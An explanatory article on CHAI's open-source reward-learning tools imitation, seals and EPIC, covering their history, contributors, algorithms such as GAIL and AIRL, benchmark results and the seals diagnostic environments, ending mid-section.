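# CHAI's open-source reward-learning tools: imitation, seals and EPIC

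## What the tools were for, and who built and maintained them

imitation, seals and EPIC are open-source research tools for AI systems that learn what people want from data. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built them between 2018 and 2023. imitation is a library of learning algorithms, seals is a set of environments for testing such algorithms, and EPIC is a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. Adam Gleave, who took a doctorate at Berkeley, worked on all three.

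The tools belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

### Rewards, policies and returns

The reward function of a household robot that clears the table after dinner is a rule that gives a number to each step the robot takes. It is usually written R(s, a, s'), where s is the state of the room before the step, a is the robot's action and s' is the state afterwards. It might give 1 point for each plate loaded into the dishwasher and subtract 5 for each plate broken. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, such as which plate to pick up next and how fast to move. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, here one evening's clearing. A hasty policy that loads nine plates and breaks the tenth has a return of 4. A careful policy that loads seven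 and breaks none has a return of 7, so it is better under this reward function. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a plate loaded at the first step counts 1, at the second 0.9 and at the third 0.81.

This rule would give the robot a point for taking a plate from a guest who is still eating. A programmer could add a penalty for that, but would then need an exception for the guest who has finished and left a crust. People can recognise a well-cleared table, but hardly anyone could write the standard down as a formula. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes the library, starts from the difficulty that for many real tasks nobody can specify the reward by hand, so the agent has to learn a reward function or a policy from people. The paper also describes tasks where the reward is easy to write but too rare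 to learn from, such as a single point for winning a game. Developers of strong game-playing systems have often had the agent imitate people first and then improve by trial and error.

Imitation learning trains a policy directly from demonstrations. For example, a person clears a table many times, and the program fits a policy that acts as that person did. The process need not produce an explicit reward function.

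Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can start from the same recordings, but it tries to infer a reward function that explains the person's behaviour. Reinforcement learning then uses that reward to train a policy. Learning the reward first may help in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the recorded movements no longer fit but the goal is still a clean table and unbroken plates.

Preference comparison needs no demonstrations. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. The program then fits a reward function that gives higher totals to the clips people prefer. This suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily perform. "Reward learning" covers both IRL and preference comparison, since each produces a reward function.

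### Equivalent rewards and normalised scores

Behaviour alone never fully determines a reward function. A robot that gets 10 points per plate and loses 50 per breakage has the same best policies as one that gets 1 and loses 5, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also leaves the best policies alone. A designer picks a function Φ that gives a number, the "potential", to each state, and adds this amount to the reward for every step:

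γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Suppose the robot stands four metres from the dishwasher with a plate in its hand, γ is 1, and Φ is minus the distance to the dishwasher in metres. Each metre towards the dishwasher earns 1 extra point and each metre away loses 1. The direct route earns 4 extra points. If the robot first wanders two metres the wrong way, it loses 2 and then gains 6, for the same total of 4. The extra points can speed up learning, because the robot gets some signal before it reaches the dishwasher by luck, but they don't favour any route there over another. A bonus of 1 point per metre forward, with no penalty for going back, would lead the robot to pace back and forth to keep collecting points.

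The general case works the same way. Over an episode of T steps the discounted shaping terms cancel in pairs, and their sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds if the episode runs on for ever, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds. What remains depends on where the agent started and on nothing that it did, so the best policies stay the best. The condition on endings matters. If episodes can stop in states with different potentials, the leftover term can favour one policy over another.

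Two reward functions are equivalent when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number c:

R'(s, a, s') = c · R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Two reward functions can assign quite different numbers and still be equivalent, meaning that they agree on everything that affects the best behaviour. Someone who checks a learned reward by subtracting it from the true one may therefore find a large error even when the two are equivalent.

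Policies are easier to compare, since each has a return, but returns come on a different scale in every task. In the tests by Gleave and colleagues, the expert policy earned 298 in Swimmer and 3,465 in Half Cheetah, both simulated bodies that have to move forward. The normalised score puts such results on one scale:

normalised score = (return of the policy − return of a random policy) / (return of the expert − return of a random policy)

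The normalised score sets a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, random actions earned −356 and the expert earned 2,408. A policy that the library trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method that trains a policy against a classifier, earned 2,126, so its normalised score is 2,482 / 2,764, or about 0.90. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as this particular expert, and a policy that does better can score above 1. The calculation needs an existing reward function, hidden from the learner, so it works on benchmarks but not on tasks for which nobody has written one.

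### What made results hard to trust

By the late 2010s researchers had several promising algorithms of these kinds, and four practical troubles in comparing them.

Researchers normally show that a new method beats an older one, the "baseline". If a minor coding detail weakens their version of the baseline, the new method looks like progress when it isn't. The imitation library's documentation gives this risk of "spurious positive results" as a main reason for the project.

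The original code was also out of date. When Gleave and colleagues surveyed the alternatives in 2022, the code that GAIL's inventors had released was more than four years old and ran on the outdated Theano framework. The inventors of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), GAIL's counterpart for learning rewards, had last updated theirs just as long ago. Neither team had accepted an outside change in the previous six months. To compare the two methods, researchers had to get both codebases working again, or rewrite them and risk introducing new discrepancies. The imitation library addressed both problems with one maintained set of algorithms, which its developers benchmarked against earlier results.

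In some standard test tasks, an episode ends early when the simulated robot falls over, so the length of the episode alone gives information about the hidden reward. seals removes such clues from familiar tasks and adds small tests that each isolate a single failure.

EPIC addressed a remaining problem: researchers judged a learned reward only by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. This "rollout method" could not show whether poor behavior came from the reward or from the training, and good behavior was evidence about only one environment and one training run. EPIC compares two reward functions directly and treats equivalent rewards as identical. Its code is in a separate CHAI library, evaluating-rewards.

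### From first commit to stable release

CHAI opened the imitation repository on GitHub on 8 December 2018. On 5 July 2019, CHAI (2019) announced the library and credited it to Steven Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer. The announcement named GAIL and AIRL as algorithms commonly used at the center, which suggests that the library began as a shared tool for CHAI's research.

The other two tools came in 2020. CHAI created the seals repository on 14 January, and the EPIC preprint followed later that year. imitation had its first numbered release in May.

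The dates below come from imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) where available, and otherwise from Ecosyste.ms' *imitation*, an entry in an open index of software projects. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation* lists who published each release on GitHub.

| Version | Date | Main content | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1.0 | 9 May 2020 | Prototypes of four algorithms, GAIL and AIRL among them | Gleave |
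| v0.1.1 | 1 September 2020 | Last release on TensorFlow 1 | Wang |
| v0.2.0 | Commit of 14 March 2021 | First release on PyTorch | Wang |
| v0.3.0 | 26 July 2022 | Preference comparison, example notebooks, Windows support | Gleave |
| v0.3.1 | 29 July 2022 | Groups of reward models, cautious reward estimates | Gleave |
| v0.4.0 | 17 July 2023 | Benchmark results, tutorials, Mac support | Gleave |
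| v1.0.0 | 31 October 2023 | First stable release, tuned settings, support for Gymnasium | Gleave |
| v1.0.1 | 7 January 2025 | Bug fix for machines with several processors | Tom Tseng |

TensorFlow and PyTorch are general frameworks for building neural networks, and moving from one to the other meant rewriting much of the library. The published versions changed framework roughly between September 2020 and March 2021. The exact date is uncertain because the release notes give no date for v0.2.0. The code labelled with that version is dated 14 March 2021, but it may have been released on a different day.

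Version 0.3.0 added preference comparison, which let the library learn from human preferences as well as demonstrations. Version 1.0.0 was more a response to changes outside the project. Most test environments in the field shared an interface called Gym, and its successor, Gymnasium, had replaced it, so the library had to switch too.

### Gleave's part and the other developers'

Gleave, who is listed first on the 2022 paper, managed the project, reviewed other people's code and made "a variety of minor code contributions", according to the paper's contribution statement. Wang was the primary developer of the original TensorFlow code. Scott Emmons led the initial port to PyTorch, with help from Toyer, who had also written first versions of several algorithms. Erik Jenner wrote the first version of preference comparison. Mohammad Taufeeque ran the benchmarks and improved the documentation,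 Juan Rocamonde edited the paper and added automatic checks on the code, and Nora Belrose added features to the algorithms. Stuart Russell, Gleave's doctoral supervisor, gave research advice.

An earlier citation for the package fits this account. At the time of v0.3.1, the package's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, was titled *Imitation Learning Baseline Implementations* and still had a 2020 citation that listed Wang first, followed by Toyer, Gleave and Emmons.

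Commit counts give a slightly different picture from the contribution statement. A commit is one recorded change to the code, of any size. Ecosyste.ms, an index separate from GitHub, counted 657 commits by 35 people as of May 2025, including 258 by Wang, 166 by Gleave and 50 by Maximilian Ernestus. These figures confirm Wang as the main author and put Gleave well ahead of everyone else, with about a quarter of all commits, which is more than the word "minor" suggests. But commit counts are a crude measure. Emmons, who led the PyTorch port, has only one commit, presumably because a large piece of joint work can be recorded as one change under one name. The contribution statement is the better guide to who did what, although it doesn't mention Ernestus, who is an author of the paper.

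For seals, the suggested citation lists Gleave first, then Pedro Freire, Wang and Toyer.

### FAR AI and the upkeep of the code

Gleave founded FAR AI, an alignment research non-profit, according to Gleave's personal web page for *imitation*. When the paper on the library came out in November 2022, six of its ten authors gave FAR AI as an affiliation. Taufeeque, Rocamonde and Belrose listed only FAR AI, while Gleave, Ernestus and Emmons also listed Berkeley. Wang, the original developer, had by then moved to ETH Zurich. On FAR AI's page for the paper, Gleave and colleagues describe Taufeeque as a research engineer there, and Rocamonde and Belrose as former staff.

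The release notes for imitation v0.3.0 credit Belrose for work on preference comparison and data storage, Ernestus for the notebooks and Taufeeque for Windows support. The notes for v1.0.0, the stable release, list 23 changes. Ernestus made eight of them, including the move to Gymnasium and the benchmark runs, and Taufeeque and Gleave made two each. The 2022 paper lists all three with a FAR AI affiliation, so if they were still there a year later, people at FAR AI made about half the changes. Volunteers and other researchers made the rest. Ernestus made all nine changes in v1.0.1. Tseng, who published that release, is among the open-source contributors thanked in the 2022 paper.

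The same people maintained seals. The project's release page on CHAI's GitHub account, HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, credits Taufeeque with automating the uploads of new versions, and Ernestus and Edoardo Pona with the move to Gymnasium. Rocamonde first contributed in the version that brought over two environments from imitation.

FAR AI became involved late and mostly maintained and extended existing code. RepositoryStats (2025), a site that tracks GitHub projects, counted 196 commits to imitation between January 2022 and February 2025, out of a total of 657. About seven in ten commits therefore date from before 2022, when Wang, Gleave and others at CHAI did most of the work on the library.

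### Activity since the stable release

Development of imitation had nearly stopped by 2025. As of the end of August 2025, the last code push Ecosyste.ms had recorded was on 7 January that year, the day v1.0.1 was released. The index counted one commit in the year to May 2025. In the year to August, users reported nine issues and outside developers proposed three changes. The maintainers closed one of the issues and merged none of the changes. In 2022, Gleave and colleagues had reported 103 accepted changes in six months, and had used the same measure to show that rival libraries were dormant.

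People kept using the package anyway. It had about 3,900 downloads a month in August 2025. Its GitHub stars, a rough sign of interest, rose from 1,443 in late March 2025, as recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *Imitation Learning Baseline Implementations*, to 1,576 five months later.

seals has been quiet for longer and has a much smaller following. As of June 2025, Ecosyste.ms gave its last push as 19 September 2023 and its stars as 46. Its developers still labelled it an "early beta" and promised more categories of tasks soon.

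## The imitation library: its algorithms, design and benchmark results

The 2022 paper on the library lists seven algorithms, and version 1.0.0 added an eighth in a trial form.

- Behavioural cloning fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state.
- DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged set of examples.
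- GAIL trains a policy against a classifier that learns to tell the policy's steps from the expert's.
- AIRL uses the same contest but builds the classifier around a reward function, which researchers can keep after training.
- Maximum causal entropy IRL suits environments with few enough states to list in a table, and finds a reward function that explains the demonstrations while assuming as little as possible beyond them.
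- Density-based reward modelling estimates how common each kind of step is in the demonstrations and gives the agent more reward for the common ones.
- Preference comparison fits a reward function to judgements about pairs of clips.
- Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), the later addition, runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for each of the expert's steps and 0 for each of the agent's own.

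Behavioural cloning is the simplest of these, and the others exist to address its main weakness, which is that small errors build up. If the table-clearing robot reaches a few centimetres to the left of where any demonstrator reached, none of its examples cover that position, so its next action is likely to be slightly worse. DAgger corrects this by using more of the expert's time, and GAIL by having the robot practise in the environment.

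### GAIL: a policy against a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, borrowed the idea from image generators that train against a detector of fake images. Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records its steps.
2. The classifier trains on a mixture of the policy's steps and the expert's. For each step it outputs a number D between 0 and 1.
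3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using a reward computed from D.

In the documentation of imitation, D is the probability that a step came from the expert, and the reward is

R = −log(1 − D)

A step with D = 0.1 receives a reward of about 0.11, one with D = 0.5 receives 0.69 and one with D = 0.9 receives 2.30. The policy therefore receives more reward when its behaviour looks like the expert's. As the policy improves, the remaining differences become subtler, and retraining the classifier on them changes the reward again. Because this reward is always positive, it biases the agent towards long episodes, a problem that seals addresses.

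The sign convention is easy to get wrong. Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels to the library's, with D near 1 for the policy's steps and near 0 for the expert's, and had the policy minimise a cost of log D. The two versions are equivalent, but copying the paper's cost into the library without swapping the labels would train the policy to behave as unlike the expert as possible.

If training succeeds completely, the classifier can no longer separate the two sources, so D is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns the same reward of 0.69. GAIL therefore produces a good policy but no usable reward function.

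Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. On most of the simulated robots, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

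### AIRL: separating the goal from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept GAIL's loop and changed the classifier, so that a reward function would survive the training. Their classifier is

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a function that the program learns. Say the policy takes an action with probability 0.2 and exp f is 0.6. Then D is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, so the step probably came from the expert. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Here that is about 1.10. The second term pays the policy extra for actions it rarely takes, which keeps it from settling on one habit too early.

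At the end of training D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this means that exp f equals the expert's probability of taking each action. So f still carries information, though not quite the right kind, because it measures how much better each action is than the expert's usual prospects from that state. This depends on the environment's layout. If someone moves the dishwasher to the other side of the kitchen, an f learned before the move still gives higher values to steps towards the old spot.

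Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s)

The h terms have the same form as potential shaping, with h in place of Φ. They capture the layout-dependent part of the reward, such as how near the robot is to the dishwasher. That should leave only the goal in g, which is a loaded dishwasher and no broken plates. Without the h terms, g would have to include the shaping too.

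Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input. The proof also requires a technical condition on how states connect. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while a version whose g also took the action as input recovered a shaped one. The restriction hurt performance in ordinary imitation: on Half Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

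The imitation library's implementation of AIRL returns the unshaped reward for use after training, according to the *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* page of its documentation. In practice, AIRL often fails to separate the reward from the shaping, and its rewards transferred poorly in the experiments with EPIC.

### Preference comparison: from choices to rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes at once. The policy acted and learned from the current reward estimate. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The program refitted the reward estimate to all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy continued training with the new estimate.

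The refitting needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the estimated rewards over the two clips, the rule is

P(first clip preferred) = exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂)

With sums of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 102 and 101 also give 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap in points between two players corresponds to a probability of winning.

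The program adjusts the reward function to make the person's choices as probable as possible. Its penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so improbable choices change the estimate most.

To allow for people pressing the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%. They also trained several reward estimates and asked about the clips on which these disagreed most, but choosing questions this way made the results worse in some tasks. Each of their experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

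imitation's *Preference Comparisons* lists only one built-in source of preferences, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. This is convenient for benchmarks, where the true reward is available and the program can make thousands of comparisons automatically. Researchers who want to learn from human judgements have to write the code to collect them.

### A shared design

All the algorithms in the 2022 paper share a base class, a code template that more specific classes inherit and modify. A researcher can therefore swap one algorithm for another with few changes to the experiment, mainly where the algorithms need different data.

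GAIL and AIRL are both subclasses of AdversarialTrainer, which contains the training loop, and they differ only in the classifier. Sharing the loop removes one source of misleading baselines. If GAIL beats AIRL in this library, the cause can't be a better training loop, although one of them may still have better settings.

Users can also replace the reinforcement learning algorithm. The library uses Stable Baselines3, a popular collection of these algorithms, and Gleave and colleagues state that users can choose any of its seven or a custom one with the same interface. AIRL limits this choice because its classifier needs π(a|s), the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. If the chosen algorithm's policy can't provide that probability, the library stops with an error.

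Automated tests run 98% of the library's code. These tests catch crashes and many obvious mistakes, but an algorithm can pass them all and still learn badly.

The 2022 paper compared the library with six other codebases:

| Codebase | Algorithms | Framework | Code covered by tests | Choice of reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | 7 | PyTorch | 98% | Yes |
| APReL | 1 | NumPy | None | Not applicable |
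| OpenAI Baselines | 1 | TensorFlow 1 | 49% | No |
| Stable Baselines2 | 1 | TensorFlow 1 | 89% | No |
| Intel Coach | 2 | TensorFlow 1 or MXNet | Over 58% | Not applicable |
| GAIL inventors' code | 2 | Theano | None | No |
| AIRL inventors' code | 4 | TensorFlow 1 | None | No |

Gleave and colleagues concluded that their library matched or surpassed the others on every measure. They considered APReL, which learns from preferences over a small number of hand-chosen features, more a complement than a rival. The library is clearly broader and more flexible than the others, but its own developers chose the measures, which cover features and maintenance. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the other codebases, so it doesn't show that the library's GAIL learns better than their implementations.

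### The 2022 benchmark and the later one

The 2022 benchmark tested four of the seven algorithms on five simulated robots, with five random seeds each. Behavioural cloning and GAIL did well on all five robots, but AIRL and DAgger each did badly on at least one. AIRL scored −110 on Ant, a normalised score of 0.09, and 722 on Walker, a two-legged robot, against the expert's 2,673. DAgger scored 442 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, against the expert's 2,631.

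Gleave and colleagues pointed out that AIRL's inventors had not tested it on Walker and DAgger's inventors had not tested it on Hopper, so the algorithms might simply do poorly there. Fu and colleagues had reported good results on Ant, but they used a custom version of the robot, on which AIRL's normalised score works out at 0.82.

The explanation for Hopper was a little weak, because DAgger extends behavioural cloning, and plain cloning scored 2,243 on the same robot. All five DAgger runs also had similar scores, which suggests a systematic fault rather than bad luck. Similarly, GAIL used the same training loop as AIRL and came close to the expert on the same Ant robot.

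Version 1.0.0 came with tuned settings, and imitation's *Benchmark Summary* gives results for the same four algorithms with ten seeds each. The table shows normalised scores, with the 2022 score to the left of each arrow and the later score to the right. The 2022 scores are calculated from the returns in the paper.

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | DAgger | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.09 → 0.98 |
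| Half Cheetah | 0.99 → 0.92 | 1.19 → 1.02 | 0.88 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 1.01 | 1.01 → 0.94 | 1.02 → 0.92 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Walker | 0.94 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.28 → 0.46 |

AIRL went from near random to near expert on Ant, and DAgger no longer failed on Hopper. Tuning probably explains much of the improvement, but the developers had also moved to new versions of the environments, and the change was large. GAIL's raw return on Hopper fell from 2,671 to 187, although each figure is close to the expert's return in the same version. Normalising the scores removes the difference in scale but not any difference in difficulty.

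AIRL fell from 0.99 to 0.63 on Half Cheetah. Better settings should not make an algorithm worse, so either the new environment is harder for AIRL or the new settings suit it less well. The change in environment or settings could also account for part of the rise on Ant, which is a reason for caution about the gains too.

AIRL was also unreliable in the later runs. Its normalised scores on Half Cheetah had a standard deviation of 0.41 across the ten seeds, against 0.02 for behavioural cloning. Its mean over all robots was 0.79, but the mean of the middle half of its runs was 0.92, so a minority of very bad runs pulled the average down. A researcher who ran it once or twice could easily overestimate or underestimate it. The confidence intervals on the page also need some care, because the interval for GAIL's middle-half mean runs from 0.965 to 0.970 and does not contain that mean, 0.957.

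Anyone who used the 2022 settings to compare a new method with AIRL on Ant would have had to beat a score of only 0.09, even though the library was maintained, well tested and meant to prevent such weak baselines. A common codebase removes some causes of weak baselines, but somebody still has to tune each algorithm for each task. Gleave and colleagues published the bad scores, so a careful user could have noticed the problem.

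An independent comparison suggests that the trouble with adversarial methods isn't specific to this library. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) wrote their own versions of seven algorithms and gave each the same tuning budget. On Half Cheetah, the demonstrations averaged a return of 787, while behavioural cloning reached 509, AIRL 24 and GAIL −863. The paper advises researchers to try non-adversarial methods first. Its numbers don't carry over directly to the library, because it used a different simulator, demonstrations from a half-trained agent, and AIRL's reward formula in GAIL. Still, behavioural cloning, the simplest method, also did well in the library's tuned results, averaging 0.93 to GAIL's 0.94.

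### Who uses it, and where it falls short

The library's most consequential adoption was by Stable Baselines3, whose developers dropped the previous version's imitation algorithms and referred users to this library instead. The Stable Baselines3 page on imitation learning lists Gleave and Ernestus among its authors, so the endorsement was not entirely independent. Still, it made the library the default choice for users of a popular package.

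A more independent recommendation comes from a December 2025 textbook, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), which teaches behavioural cloning, DAgger and GAIL. It suggests the library as a practical resource, along with ML-Agents, a toolkit for the Unity game engine. The 2022 comparison of codebases does not include ML-Agents.

Researchers mostly use the library as a source of standard methods, which is what its developers intended. *GRAIL* (2026) studies goal recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. It ran the library's behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL in a grid world and on a robotic arm, after trying several batch sizes and learning rates over several seeds. Judging by its 2022 scores, AIRL needs this kind of tuning.

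*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) used only the library's behavioural cloning, as a baseline for a method that learns how teams work together. The researchers used the inventors' own code for IQ-Learn, a newer algorithm, and built their multi-agent version of GAIL on another codebase. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025), a paper on modelling how bees make decisions, describes GAIL and AIRL in almost the same words as the library's documentation, which suggests that its comparison methods also came from the library.

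The library's main limit today is probably that users must look elsewhere for newer methods. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes a line of work since GAIL that aims to make it more stable and more widely applicable. The library offers the original GAIL, and has added only one algorithm, SQIL, since the 2022 paper.

The project's README on HumanCompatibleAI's GitHub marks maximum causal entropy IRL and SQIL as unsuitable for continuous states and actions, which rules them out for most robots. Experiments built on the old Gym interface need conversion because the library has switched to Gymnasium.

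Gavenski, Luck and Rodrigues (2024) complained in *Imitation Learning Datasets* that the library's functions for recording demonstrations support only a strict format that doesn't suit most current research code. They were presenting a competing toolkit and gave no example of a failure. But the complaint fits the experience of the team-behaviour researchers, whose code came from several sources and all had to learn from the same demonstrations.

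## The seals environments: removing hidden clues and isolating failures

An algorithm's benchmark score also depends on the environment, and many standard environments reveal part of the reward it is supposed to infer. In CartPole, for example, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre.

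Suppose a learner has seen no demonstrations and has settled on a reward of +1 for every step. Dropping the pole after three steps gives a return of 3, and keeping it up for ten steps gives 10. Reinforcement learning will therefore train the agent to balance the pole, although the learned reward contains no information about poles. A reward of +1 per step favors longer episodes in any task. If the reward is −1 per step, the agent learns to end the episode quickly, which is the right behavior in MountainCar, another standard task, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. According to imitation's documentation, an algorithm can solve both tasks by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

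Ending episodes early is useful in ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent wastes less time in situations that are already won or lost. It misleads only when the reward is meant to be unknown, because the stopping rule reveals what whoever wrote it counted as success or failure.

### Biases towards long or short episodes

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is positive at every step. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how well an agent could perform because of that alone. They provided no demonstrations and used an untrained classifier that output 0.5 at every step, so the agent earned 0.69 per step whatever it did. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the agent still reached a return of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations.

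The same bias does harm when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. These could represent the table-clearing robot at the table with a plate, the robot at the dishwasher, and the plate loaded. The expert walks over and loads the plate, while a dithering policy walks over, walks back, walks over again and then loads it. Walking over makes up half of each policy's steps, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. Loading makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the dithering policy's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. Walking back gets no reward, because the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99 and natural logarithms, the expert's return is 1.78 and the dithering policy's is 2.44, so GAIL rewards dithering more. In tests with a simulated robot arm that had to finish as fast as possible, an agent with this reward failed completely,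 even with 600 human demonstrations.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training most rewards are negative because the classifier easily identifies the agent's clumsy steps. As a result, the agent often learns to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this bias with an algorithm that treats the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays for ever, and learns a reward for that state instead of leaving it at zero. If the expert never falls over, the classifier can then learn that ending the episode is bad. However, the stopping rule still gives away information. According to the imitation documentation, the algorithm only lets all algorithms exploit this leak equally well. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that an episode may be able to end in several ways, only some of which complete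 the task. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm gives all of them the same final state.

### Familiar tasks without the clues

seals deals with the leak by making every episode the same length. If all episodes last T steps, adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to every policy's return, and the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent that earns +1 per step then has no reason to prefer standing to lying on the floor.

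In the *seals User Guide* (2020), Gleave, Freire and colleagues call the adapted benchmarks "renovated environments". Besides hiding where episodes end, the developers aimed to remove scores from what the agent observes and to add any information needed to compute the reward. In the seals versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker, the simulation keeps running after the robot falls. Half Cheetah and Swimmer never ended early, even in the original versions. All five include the robot's position in the observation, which is needed to compute the reward for moving forward. Gleave and colleagues used these five environments for the imitation library's 2022 benchmark, so GAIL's near-expert scores there can't have come from a bias toward long episodes.

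For tasks with a natural end, the seals code offers two wrappers, which are layers of code around an existing environment. One restarts the environment without signalling that an episode has ended. The other repeats a final observation, ignores the agent's actions and gives a fixed reward, zero by default, until the time limit.

The Atari games in seals have episodes of constant length, but the score on the screen is another leak. seals can black out rectangles of the image that show the score or related clues, such as the number of enemy ships left. However, the release notes from HumanCompatibleAI list this masking for only seven games, and the package page, HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, says that most Atari environments still show the score.

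The imitation library enforces the same principle. By default, it stops with an error if someone trains GAIL, AIRL or preference comparison on episodes of varying length. Behavioural cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single steps. Users can switch the check off, and the documentation gives some acceptable reasons for doing so. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot falls over, the stopping rule reveals very little about how to solve the cube.

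### Small tasks that each test one ability

Even without leaks, a poor score on a simulated robot doesn't reveal what went wrong. The algorithm might explore too little, cope badly with noise or contain a bug. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, therefore built a set of much smaller tasks, which they compare to unit tests, the short checks that programmers write for individual parts of a program. They followed three design rules:

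- Isolation: each task tests one ability, or the absence of one common fault, so a failure points to its cause.
- Parsimony: each task is as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly, works with many algorithms and allows many repetitions.
- Coverage: the whole set tests a broad range of abilities.

seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* lists nine of them. RiskyPath tests whether an algorithm understands chance. The agent can take a safe route to the goal, through one intermediate state, for a reward of 1. Or it can gamble on a shortcut, which leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state with a reward of −100. The gamble is worth

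0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5

on average, so a sensible demonstrator always takes the safe route.

Maximum entropy IRL, the forerunner of the causal version in the imitation library, assumes that the demonstrator follows each path with probability proportional to exp R, where R is the path's return. Under the true rewards, the safe route and the lucky gamble each get a weight of exp(1), or about 2.7. The unlucky gamble gets exp(−100), which is practically zero, so the model predicts that a demonstrator will gamble about half the time and always win. If arriving sooner increases the return, the model predicts even more gambling, because the shortcut saves a step. The model wrongly treats the outcome of the gamble as something the demonstrator can choose.

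Maximum causal entropy IRL assumes that the demonstrator controls only the actions. It therefore judges the gamble by its average, and compares roughly exp(1) with exp(−49.5), so the safe route wins almost every time. In the experiments, the older method did badly on RiskyPath and the causal one did well. (The transition list in the paper's appendix has no route to the −100 state, but this looks like a slip, since the results fit the version in the main text.)

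EarlyTerm tests whether an algorithm is biased toward longer or shorter episodes. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every step earns +1, so staying is best, and in the other every step earns −1, so leaving is best. An algorithm with a fixed bias will do well on one version and badly on the other.

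The Branching environment tests exploration. The agent makes ten choices in a row with two options each, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. An agent that chooses at random finds the goal once in 1,024 attempts on average.

In InitShift, the learner starts somewhere the expert never visited. The environment is a tree with two levels of left-or-right choices. The expert starts at the top and goes right twice, for a reward of 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. A learner that copies the expert goes right and gets the worse result.

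The other five tasks test whether an algorithm can ignore irrelevant numbers, control a continuous movement, handle many inputs at once, reach goals in unfamiliar positions and sort a list.

### Same algorithm, opposite results

Freire and colleagues ran six methods on these tasks, several in more than one implementation. Each ran for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds. The researchers did no tuning and mostly kept the default settings.

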